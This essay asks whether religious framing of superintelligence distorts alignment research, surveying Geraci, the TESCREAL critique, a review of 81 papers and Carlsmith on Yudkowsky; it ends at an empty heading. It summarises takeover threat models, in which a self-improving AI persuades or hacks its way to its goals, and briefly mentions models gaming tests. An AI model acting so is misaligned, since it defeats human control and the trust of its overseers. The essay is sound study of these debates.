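# Does religious framing of superintelligence distort alignment research priorities?

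## What does it mean to call superintelligence a religious idea?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The field grew partly out of the fear that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics often call that fear religious. They say it retells the old story of the end of the world with a machine in God's place, and that people who believe it work on an imaginary danger while neglecting real problems.

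Nothing in the definition implies unlimited power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the kind of system that worries him. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It can operate equipment through a computer, but it has no body of its own, and the response time of the physical world may hold it back.

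The theologian Svenungsson explains in *Millenarianism* that eschatology is the general name for doctrines about the last things. Apocalypticism is a kind of eschatology whose adherents believe that history runs on a fixed course, that the present age is about to end in crisis, and that good will then triumph over evil. Millenarianism, a narrower form of apocalypticism, is the expectation of a period of peace on Earth before the final judgment, and it goes back to a single passage in the Book of Revelation. Calling belief in superintelligence a secular eschatology means that it has the same structure as these doctrines but does not involve God.

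### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed comparison. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His later encyclopedia entry, *Apocalypticism* (2013), lists four features. It puts a dualism of good and evil first, and it pairs the hope for a new world with a "transcendent guarantor", usually a god, who will soon bring that world about.

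Geraci found these features mainly in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Geraci goes through the parallel, with page references, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

The dualism in these books sets the mind, which is what matters, against a body that holds it back. This is the loosest of the matches, since a body that learns slowly is not much like an evil power at war with a good one. Alienation fits more naturally. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die within decades, and Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

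Moravec and Kurzweil replace the God who guarantees rescue in the ancient texts with evolution, first biological and then technological. Both men extrapolated from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil made it part of a broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially. Both thought this growth would inevitably, and soon, lead to the Singularity, when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes human intelligence.

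The new world is cyberspace, and people enter it by uploading, which means copying the mind from the brain into a machine. Uploaded minds live at first in robot bodies and later without physical bodies. They can copy themselves, so they need not die. The dead can return too, because on this view a person is a pattern of neural activity, and a good enough simulation of the pattern is the person. Finally, the minds spread through space and turn the matter of the universe into a vast thinking computer, which Kurzweil describes as the universe waking up.

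Geraci's reading of those particular books is hard to fault, because Kurzweil himself called the work a "spiritual quest" and referred to the need for a new religion. The wider group was less uniform, as Geraci acknowledges. Kevin Warwick, for example, expected humans to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

But Moravec and Kurzweil were promising salvation, and neither wrote these books as an alignment researcher. Moravec thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers would soon stop making it, whereas alignment research starts from the worry that a system might sell very well and still pursue aims nobody intended. Geraci's findings about advocates of uploading therefore apply to alignment only with further argument.

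In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) lays out six stages of a typical millenarian story and finds each in current talk about AI: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, a saving intervention and a utopia. The threat is a misaligned superintelligence, and the saviour is the researcher who solves alignment. The fit is neat partly because Thelot draws on two groups of people. The flawed human body, the prophecy of release from it and the digital paradise come from optimists in the tradition of Kurzweil, while the idea of a threat to survival comes from people who warn about AI. Some people hold both sets of beliefs, but someone who expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone and has no interest in uploading believes only the middle of the story.

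### Three uses of religious framing

Religious framing means describing or thinking of AI in terms of gods, salvation, prophecy or apocalypse. Believers, scholars and opponents all do this, for different purposes.

Some people who build AI use religious language themselves. The clearest example is Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and founded a church called Way of the Future, in 2015 according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023). *Wired* covered the church in *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2017). In its filing with the US tax authorities, quoted in Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the church promised the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.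 In 2023 he announced a revival with a "couple thousand people", and spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". Those are attributes of the God of the philosophers, and they go far beyond anything in Amodei's description.

But a builder who uses religious language may be talking about what people will do with machines, not about a machine god. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, after the clay creature that sacred text brings to life in Jewish legend. Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* recounts that Wiener compared the misuse of automation for private profit or nuclear war to the sin of sorcery.

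Scholars such as Geraci use religious vocabulary to describe a structure. The description is neutral in principle. Geraci writes that the religious content of these books deserves open discussion whether or not their predictions come true.

Opponents of nearly every kind use the same words as an accusation. Among critics of the industry, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski was early to do so. *Whose Safety?* (2026), drawing on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, attributes "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies" to the AI safety community. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes tech "prophets" who present a God-like AI as inevitable. Kahn (2026) makes the accusation in the title of an essay, *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*.

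Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of AI runs on, does not oppose the industry, but he told an interviewer that some chief executives who issue apocalyptic warnings have a "God complex", as Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*. A few months earlier, Huang had said, "I guess someday we will have God AI", and minutes later complained of an "end of the world narrative", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques well respected people*.

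Amodei makes the accusation too. He warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", and in 2024 he objected to AI leaders who talk as if each were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that he rejects this pattern and then repeats it for forty-five pages. We can't learn much about who believes what from a label that fits the critics' targets, the critics' own allies and the people who reject it.

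The same problem arose in the mid-twentieth century, when the scholars Eric Voegelin, Karl Löwith and Norman Cohn traced communism and Nazism back to Christian apocalyptic hopes. In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, Jones (2022) revives two replies from the 1960s. Judith Shklar objected that such comparisons blur real differences between traditions. Hans Blumenberg added that they are often used to discredit views, since the word "apocalyptic" makes a view sound irrational before anyone has examined it.

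### Descent, structure and social function

Calling superintelligence a religious idea can mean that the idea descends from religion, that it is structured like a religion, or that it functions socially like one. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that the idea of superintelligence descends from religion is a historical one. A resemblance between two texts cannot establish it, because the resemblance may have another source. Jones compares the mistake to seeing a neighbour's wet driveway and concluding that it rained, when a sprinkler could also be the cause. He proposes that scholars claim apocalyptic influence only where a secular writer explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. Jones accepts that this rule will miss some real influence, and says that without such references we cannot know whether there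 was any.

The earlier debate also shows how hard it is to establish a claim of descent. Voegelin and Löwith made Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages, central to their histories, but neither had read him at first hand. Later research, which Svenungsson surveys, found little evidence that Joachim's writings directly influenced modern utopias. It did find an indirect link through radical Franciscans who reworked his ideas to the Reformation preacher Thomas Müntzer, whom Friedrich Engels admired.

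For AI, Geraci offers stronger evidence of religious influence than resemblance alone, citing Kurzweil's own religious language and a comparison with Japan. He argues that in Japan, Shinto and Buddhist ideas let people treat robots as partners with a place in the sacred order, and that popular writers on robotics there show less of the religious drive he finds in the West. We would expect such a difference if the surrounding religion shapes hopes for machines. But Geraci calls the research on Japan a tentative first step, and it concerns robots and uploading and does not address concerns about misaligned AI.

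Whether beliefs about superintelligence have a religious structure depends on which features are compared. Blumenberg distinguished eschatology, in which an event breaks into history from outside, from belief in progress, which extrapolates from something already present. Kurzweil's exponential curves fit belief in progress, although his idea that the dead will be resurrected is closer to Revelation. The fear of misaligned AI resembles apocalypticism in expecting an imminent crisis, but it usually lacks a guarantor and the assured triumph of good. People who think research can change the outcome also do not believe that it is fixed. A single writer can treat one development as fixed and another as open, as Amodei does when he calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable" but denies that misalignment is inevitable or even probable from first principles.

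The social claim is that belief in superintelligence gives communities of believers meaning, belonging and leaders to revere, and that members face consequences for doubting it. Geraci argues that transhumanist groups, which hope to overcome human limits through technology, serve religious functions like these. He relies on the historian David Chidester's broad definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition would also cover much philosophy and science fiction. *Whose Safety?* reports a more neutral description of AI safety as an "epistemic community" with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funders, which would fit many academic fields. Deciding between the religious description and this one requires evidence about how members form and revise their beliefs.

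### From framing to distortion

Even if all three claims were true, they would not show that religious framing distorts research priorities. A field's research portfolio is how it divides its people, money and papers among problems. Religious framing distorts that portfolio only if it changes what people believe about AI, those beliefs change which problems researchers choose or funders pay for, and the resulting portfolio is worse than the one the evidence would justify.

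Geraci's findings show that some steps in a chain like this can hold while others fail. He concluded that Apocalyptic AI "has no bearing on the details of robotics research". Many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Of the robotics hobbyists he surveyed, 30 percent had read at least one of the books, but that doesn't show that they believed what they read, let alone built anything differently because of it.

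Geraci saw more influence on funding. Kurzweil testified in Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme that became law in December 2003, and Geraci writes that advocacy "by Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending on the field. This claim does not separate Kurzweil's influence from that of the other advocates, or the effect of his talk of transcending biology from that of the ordinary economic case for a new technology.

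A belief about AI risk may also lead to the religious language. Someone who has concluded on other grounds that AI could end humanity may use the word "apocalypse" because it is the strongest word available. The framing and the research choice would then appear together without either causing the other.

If Kurzweil's vision did double the nanotechnology budget, whether that was a distortion depends on how much funding nanotechnology deserved. Calling alignment priorities "worse" likewise requires a baseline, an estimate of how researchers would divide their effort if they considered only how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and how much further work would help.

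Religious framing can change research priorities without distorting them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the evidence justifies putting 30 percent of alignment effort into superintelligence, but that without any religious framing the field would put in 10 percent, because distant dangers are easy to ignore. If the framing raises the share to 25 percent, it improves the field's priorities. If it raises the share to 60 percent, the field ends up further from the justified figure than it would have been, and the critics are right. Let *b* be the justified share, *c* the share without the framing and *a* the actual share. The framing has an effect whenever *a* differs from *c*, but it distorts only when |*a* − *b*| is greater than |*c* − *b*|.

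*b* can't be measured directly, and estimates of it depend on what people expect from AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or decades away will set *b* near zero and see distortion in almost any work on the subject, while someone who expects it within a few years may think the same research portfolio does far too little. They disagree about how AI could cause harm and how soon, so the estimate has to come from evidence on those points. Anyone who lowers *b* because the scenario resembles the Book of Revelation is assuming the distortion they set out to prove.

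## What is the strongest case that apocalyptic belief misdirects the field?

To show that apocalyptic belief leads alignment researchers to work on the wrong problems, a critic has to explain how the belief changes what they do at work. A likeness to the Book of Revelation isn't enough. The better critics do offer an explanation, though they disagree about what the mechanism is, and even about whether the people at the top believe what they say.

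### The idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski made the case in an October 2016 talk to web developers in Zagreb. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He was criticizing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Cegłowski first sets out the six premises of the argument he means to attack: thinking minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; minds far smarter than ours are possible; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals were. Anyone who accepts all six should expect that once a machine can design better machines without help, its intelligence will climb until it meets some natural limit. By then it will be able to persuade or hack its way to whatever it wants.

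He argues against this in two ways. Suppose people in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the "inside view" asks how they know and weighs their answers. Someone taking the "outside view" notices the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and closes the door however good their answers are.

Cegłowski's arguments from the inside are objections to the premises. He argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know that a machine could maximize it. He also argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, and gives the example that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier. Finally, he says that the AI that worked in 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on large amounts of data, and that these networks had no obvious part that a machine could keep tuning to make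 itself smarter.

Cegłowski's charge of misdirection comes from the outside view and starts with the idea that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number of future lives can outweigh any present good. In an invented example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁴ future lives has an expected value of 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Someone who trusts this calculation will rank AI above malaria, war and global warming, and for them, Cegłowski says, "it's not rational to work on any other problem". A synopsis of the talk, reposted on timboucher.ca, describes the ideas as a hazard that infects smart people and makes them "useless for more practical work".

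Nothing then corrects these people, because the subject offers no experiments that could prove them wrong. Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" and says that enthusiasts gain credibility with one another by following a chain of reasoning to its most outlandish conclusion. Believers also imagine building something with God's attributes, which lets even atheists have the comforts of faith, and Cegłowski thinks ideas that appeal to religious instincts are hard to uproot.

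Cegłowski illustrates the harm with the atomic bomb. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos checked whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire. He asks his audience to imagine that the physicists had thought about nothing else and had forgotten that they were also making nuclear weapons. He compares the forgotten weapons to what he considers the real problems of machine learning, such as surveillance, the exploitation of some people by others, and immoral behaviour that careless designers build into automated systems.

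The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. He calls the worry about the atmosphere legitimate, and the physicists were right to do the calculation. They could finish it quickly because they understood nuclear reactions well, and nobody understands AI that well. So the analogy is a reason not to give the extreme case all of a field's attention, but it doesn't settle how much attention that case should get.

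The objection to multiplying by trillions of future people also applies to only some of those it criticizes. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ten percent of the roughly eight billion people alive is 800 million, so someone who shares his estimate can make AI a priority without counting future people. That estimate may be far too high, but the fault would then lie in the evidence for it, not in the multiplication.

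Cegłowski said that AI risk could not be studied by experiment "given our current technology". That was a claim about 2016, and it no longer holds for any alignment question that researchers can now test on a working system. Within three months, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align superintelligence, answered his inside arguments by publishing Gray (2017), *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Gray examined in detail whether the core idea was right before discussing how people argue about it.

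### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, locate the trouble in the goal itself. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that usually means a system able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask how building AGI came to seem an unquestioned aim of AI research. They answer with a family of ideologies whose initials make up the acronym:

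- Transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology
- Extropianism, an early organized form of transhumanism
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that the Singularity is near, and the wish to bring it about well
- Cosmism, the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe
- Rationalism, here an internet-based community devoted to better reasoning
- Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation
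- Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the drive for AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that eugenic attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement. According to the summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's institute, the people building AGI produce systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

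Gebru and Torres include alignment researchers in their argument because, in their view, these researchers try to make AGI safe without seriously questioning whether anyone can or should build it. The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints in part, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific applications. For a program that reads chest X-rays, for example, engineers know what goes into it, what a correct answer is and how many errors a hospital can tolerate, so they can test whether it is safe. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and to give up on a "presumably all-knowing system".

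That argument about testing is the best part of the thesis, and it doesn't depend on the rest. Readers could accept it even if they had never heard of eugenics or if they feared superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are clearly rationalists, but they don't treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, while effective altruists often warn against it. Torres, whom DAIR quotes, responds to such disagreements by calling the two groups' visions of the future "more or less identical". Even if they are, people who want the same utopia can disagree completely about whether to halt AI research this year, and a theory about research priorities has to explain that disagreement.

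James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue broadly that the TESCREAL thesis works like a conspiracy theory and dismisses a left-wing tradition of hope for technology. They are not defending Silicon Valley. The notes to their podcast appearance, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), list the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives among the topics. If a socialist and a libertarian can both be transhumanists, we can infer little about which research someone would fund from their place in the TESCREAL bundle. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

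Arguments from an idea's ancestry can also be turned against the critics who make them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, argues that the critics' talk of "millenarianism" echoes theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. The scholar of religion Suzanne van Geuns makes a more damaging point in *Beginning the intelligence age*, an essay in The Immanent Frame. She writes that eugenics was ordinary science in its day and that statistics developed through and alongside it. The association with eugenics is therefore too widespread to discredit a field on its own. Eugenicists helped to invent the methods used in clinical trials, for example, but few people would conclude that a trial is distorted for that reason.

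The label has spread despite this. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, applies it to a movement that Sammons calls an "ape of Catholicism", a complaint that Gebru and Torres do not make.

### A review of 81 papers

Cegłowski, Gebru and Torres argue largely from the ideas of prominent people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at what scholars publish, in a review called *AI going rogue?*

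On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two indexes of academic journals, for papers that paired AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "uncontrollable" or "rogue" AI. The search returned 233 results, 159 from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers that dealt mainly with existential risk and AI's part in it. They dropped 29 of these after reading them in full, which left 81.

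At least two of the three researchers read each paper and used a coding sheet to record how it defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how it treated time and probability, and which material, institutional and social conditions it discussed. They read interpretively, noting metaphors, exaggerations and omissions.

Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people and treated progress as a contest in chess, Go and benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). A considerable proportion also tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality, and another divided history into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious. Papers that invoked such properties tended to switch from "AI" to "AGI" without defining AGI, and some showed what Bareis and colleagues call an "almost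 messianic confidence" that machines would reach it.

Bareis and colleagues were just as critical of the numbers in the papers they reviewed. Several papers cited a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others speculated that using language models could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. The reviewers say that both the alarming figures and the reassuring one make guesses look precise and make authors look like experts.

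They were most struck that almost no paper discussed the chips, training data, server farms, investors and tolerable political climate that AI needs. The papers described AI as growing more capable as if by itself. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad pointed to physical limits on transistor density and to falling research productivity. Another author compared runaway AI to a corporate market that can already manipulate people better than any human can.

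Bareis and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. Its main questions, slightly condensed, are these:

- Does the author justify claims about progress with games, challenges and benchmarks?
- Does the author equate human abilities with those of machines, and with which metaphors?
- Does the definition of AI rest on speculative properties, or shift from AI to AGI? If it shifts, what turns one into the other, and what would prove that humanity had lost control?
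- Does the author project growth as linear, exponential or contingent, and treat catastrophe as something one can calculate?
- Does the argument take account of economic, material and political conditions, including who owns the infrastructure?
- Do the authors or their organizations stand to gain from attention to AI?

These are good questions to ask about any forecast. A careful threat model, which explains how a harm would come about, should include the answers. The complaint about leaving out chips and server farms is especially fair, because an author who ignores them can't say when a danger becomes possible or what might stop it.

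The complaint about definitions is weaker. One of the reviewed papers defines dangerous systems as those that outperform humans in some strategically important domains, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues classify this as a "functionalist and engineering-based understanding" of capabilities, which they present as part of the problem. But the definition doesn't require a system to be conscious, and researchers can measure much of what it describes, so it is more useful than sentience for testing whether a system is dangerous.

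Bareis and colleagues report their findings in phrases like "many", "a considerable proportion" and "almost no", without counts, so readers can't tell whether sentience mattered in twenty of the 81 papers or in fifty. They also infer from the texts that a narrative has psychological effects, but did not test this on readers.

A larger problem is that the review searched for papers that use words like "extinction" and "rogue", and then found dramatic rhetoric in them. An engineer who studies why a model games its tests may never use those words, and probably doesn't publish in an indexed journal either, since most alignment work appears in preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts, which the review doesn't cover.

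Bareis and colleagues restricted their review to indexed papers because they expected peer review to select the better arguments. But the carelessness of those papers doesn't imply that unindexed work is worse, because the two groups differ in more than peer review. Alignment researchers often choose preprints because their field moves faster than journals do, and the two literatures ask different questions. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss some scientific views, and they suspect that critics publish elsewhere. The review is good evidence about a body of journal writing on existential risk up to September 2024, but it contains very little evidence about the daily work of alignment researchers.

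It also bundles different views together, as the TESCREAL label does. In their introduction, Bareis and colleagues credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking. But Andreessen promotes what people with that agenda fear. In his 2023 manifesto, which van Geuns quotes, he announces with delight that we are "poised for an intelligence takeoff".

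### Money and authority

O'Sullivan gives the fullest account of how belief would reach the research portfolio. Philanthropists who identify with effective altruism put significant money into AI safety research, and money shapes what researchers study. Universities that want funding set up centres for AI safety and existential risk. Young researchers see where the money and prestige are and plan their careers accordingly. Governments follow, and O'Sullivan notes that a US executive order of 2023 mentioned civil rights and labour but put its most forceful duties on the developers of very large models. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

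Meanwhile, he writes, handheld devices control the movements of Amazon warehouse workers, and content moderators in poor countries watch images of abuse for a fraction of Californian pay. Social media algorithms promote content that triggers anxiety, depression and eating disorders. He says these psychological harms get a "fraction of the attention and resources" that go to preventing a hypothetical catastrophe.

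Other researchers can check this mechanism, because grants and job moves leave records. But O'Sullivan doesn't give figures for either side, so his "fraction" could be a half or a hundredth. He also concedes that the early theorists of superintelligence, whose work he compares to medieval theology, clarified questions of control that later informed more grounded work on safety.

The science writer Philip Ball is more concerned with who gets believed. He wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) after a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger then supported him with the estimate of more than 10 percent. Ball was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where such claims come from. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations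 nobody else can understand, and that politicians and the press have few resources for questioning it. He says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities.

Ball describes the story as one that the AI industry imposes, but his own examples fit this poorly. Coxon gave up his job to accuse two AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Bostrom and Hawking, whom Ball lists among the earlier prophets, were not selling AI. Exposing the framing around a probability also doesn't show that the probability is wrong. Hubinger's figure, if right, would matter a great deal no matter who profited from it, and anyone who rejects it has to show why it is wrong.

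O'Sullivan and Ball also differ on whether the leaders are sincere. O'Sullivan says of the 2023 fight over OpenAI's leadership that "it was about profit". Ball thinks the industry has been so successful that it now seems to believe its own myth. The remedy depends on which of them is right. Better arguments might change the priorities of executives who believe the prophecy, but executives who only use it will keep doing so for as long as it raises money. In that case, the fault lies with their incentives rather than with anything like a faith. A company may well contain both, with believers on the safety team and salesmen above them, but a critic then has to say which group decides what the researchers study.

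The religion scholar Liz Bucar (2026) makes the more modest claim, in *Time*'s *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, that tech leaders' eschatologies shape how they develop AI behind closed doors. She uses the word broadly to mean anyone's beliefs about where things are headed and what that implies for the present, and counts political optimism as an example. On that definition the critics have eschatologies too, including O'Sullivan, who hopes for democratically governed machines. Merely having one can't be the problem, so the argument has to depend on whether a particular picture of the future is accurate.

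Van Geuns comes closest to arguing that apocalyptic belief misdirects the field. She strongly dislikes the prophecies, but she faults Torres for using "secular religion" as an accusation and calls the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost". It led her to ask who owns intelligence. As AI executives tell it, intelligence used to belong to whole societies and is now passing to proprietary models that people rent by subscription. Her worry about ownership would still apply if superintelligence never arrived.

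### What the case predicts

If apocalyptic belief does steer the field, it should leave traces that someone could look for.

One form of misdirection is neglect of present harms. Cegłowski and O'Sullivan both imply that work on superintelligence takes effort away from surveillance, bias and bad working conditions. If they are right, researchers who hold the apocalyptic belief should do less work on such problems than similar researchers who don't, and the gap should grow as the belief spreads. Counting papers on each subject won't test this, because the critics need to show that alignment work displaces work on present harms. It does when a graduate student who would have studied biased policing software works on alignment instead, but not when a physicist who would have gone into finance does.

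The case also implies that believers will disregard disconfirming evidence. O'Sullivan points out that since the mid-twentieth century researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the date keeps slipping. The believers he describes would stay just as confident after a failed forecast and keep arguments whose premises no longer hold. Cegłowski's inside view provides a way to test this. The scenarios he attacked had a program redesigning itself, whereas the systems that succeeded learned from huge amounts of data. Researchers who follow the evidence would have dropped or rebuilt whatever depended on the older picture. The test is fair only if it also applies to critics, some of whom still repeat objections from 2016.

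Finally, if apocalyptic belief misdirects the field, researchers should favor problems that make sense only for an agent of unbounded knowledge or power, even when they have real systems of known ability to study. Cegłowski's example is the search for a "moral fixed point", a set of values that would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification. O'Sullivan's is acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate cooperate by predicting one another. But idealization is an ordinary scientific tool, as when physicists study frictionless planes. Using unlimited agents in proofs therefore supports the critics' case only if researchers forget that real machines have limits when they discuss them.

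## Does resemblance to religion count against an argument?

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but chemists tested the idea by other means and found that benzene is a ring. Similarly, fear of superintelligence could come from the Book of Revelation and still be justified.

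In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for existential risk, calls attacks on an idea's origins "genealogical undermining". His example is Löwith, who argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in disguise. Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Christianity had taught Europeans to expect history to have a purpose and an end. When the end failed to arrive, people used the idea of progress to meet that expectation. The idea is reasonable, since people do accumulate knowledge, but they overstretch it when they use it to explain where all of history is going.

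Moynihan also suspects that people stretch the idea of existential risk too far. He considers extinction a modern idea and almost the opposite of apocalypse, because an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction leaves nobody to care about right and wrong. But he sees older religious thinking in the hope that an aligned AI would bring history to a final, perfect state. People can think a misaligned AI would be dangerous without sharing that hope. An idea's origins can therefore help us find claims that go beyond the evidence, but we still have to check each one.

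He also points out that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics in much the same way. Climate scientists have a good answer, because most of the main climate models published since the 1970s projected later warming roughly correctly. Alignment researchers have no comparable record on superintelligence. That is a fair criticism, but it concerns evidence and would be just as strong if their arguments didn't resemble religion.

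### Would people believe it anyway?

A debunking argument tries to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it were true. Suppose a father believes his daughter is the best violinist in her school, and would believe it however she played. The other parents can't learn anything about her playing from his opinion, although she may well be the best. If a debunking argument succeeds, it removes one reason for accepting the belief, which is that the believers seem to know something. It doesn't show that the belief is false, and it gives no reason for doubt to someone with independent evidence, such as a judge who has heard every violinist in the school.

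To debunk a belief about AI, a critic needs to find a cause that would produce the belief even if it were false. Optimists' beliefs plausibly have such a cause. In "Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, James Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noted that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's own expected lifespan. If a predicted date depends on the predictor's age, it is weak evidence about the technology.

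Wishful thinking is a much worse explanation of why some people expect AI to kill them. Marc Andreessen offered other explanations in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay published by his investment firm, a16z. He wrote that some builders of AI confess guilt to boast of their importance, that safety researchers earn their living from alarm, and that "AI risk" has become a cult. Any of these could sustain a false belief, but he doesn't show that they explain this one. The same reasoning also applies to him, since his firm invests in AI and has a motive to deny the danger whether or not it is real. Andreessen himself says that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

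Cegłowski explained belief in superintelligence as a way for atheists to get the comforts of faith. That is hard to reconcile with the outlook of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "deep atheism" in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In Carlsmith's account, Yudkowsky disbelieves in God and also doesn't trust nature, tradition, institutions or even intelligence to be good. Yudkowsky writes that above the rescuer there is "only nothingness".

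Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this. If a perfect God made everything, a believer can trust that something good lies behind whatever exists, even without seeing it. Without God, what is real has no such link to what is good. Something may still turn out to be good, but nobody has grounds to expect that before looking. Yudkowsky also thinks that human values are a narrow target, so most ways of arranging the world would miss it.

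He applies the same reasoning to minds. Intelligence helps an agent get what it wants without determining what it wants, so an AI won't become kind just by thinking harder. Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's desires, and a few might expect a clever enough machine to discover and follow them. As Carlsmith says, few realists would rely on this and skip the training meant to make an AI behave well. Anyone who did would be trusting in a benevolent order, which is closer to religious faith than Yudkowsky's fear is.

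A critic could still try to debunk the deep atheist's view by pointing to its origins. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and says that losing his trust in the sanity of the people around him made him a rationalist. Someone with that history might expect disaster whatever the evidence. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. He argues that how far to trust something is mostly an empirical question and that constant vigilance has downsides, and he finds Yudkowsky less convincing on the failings of institutions than on death. But Yudkowsky's outlook can't explain why thousands of other people are worried.

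### The record of failed prophecies

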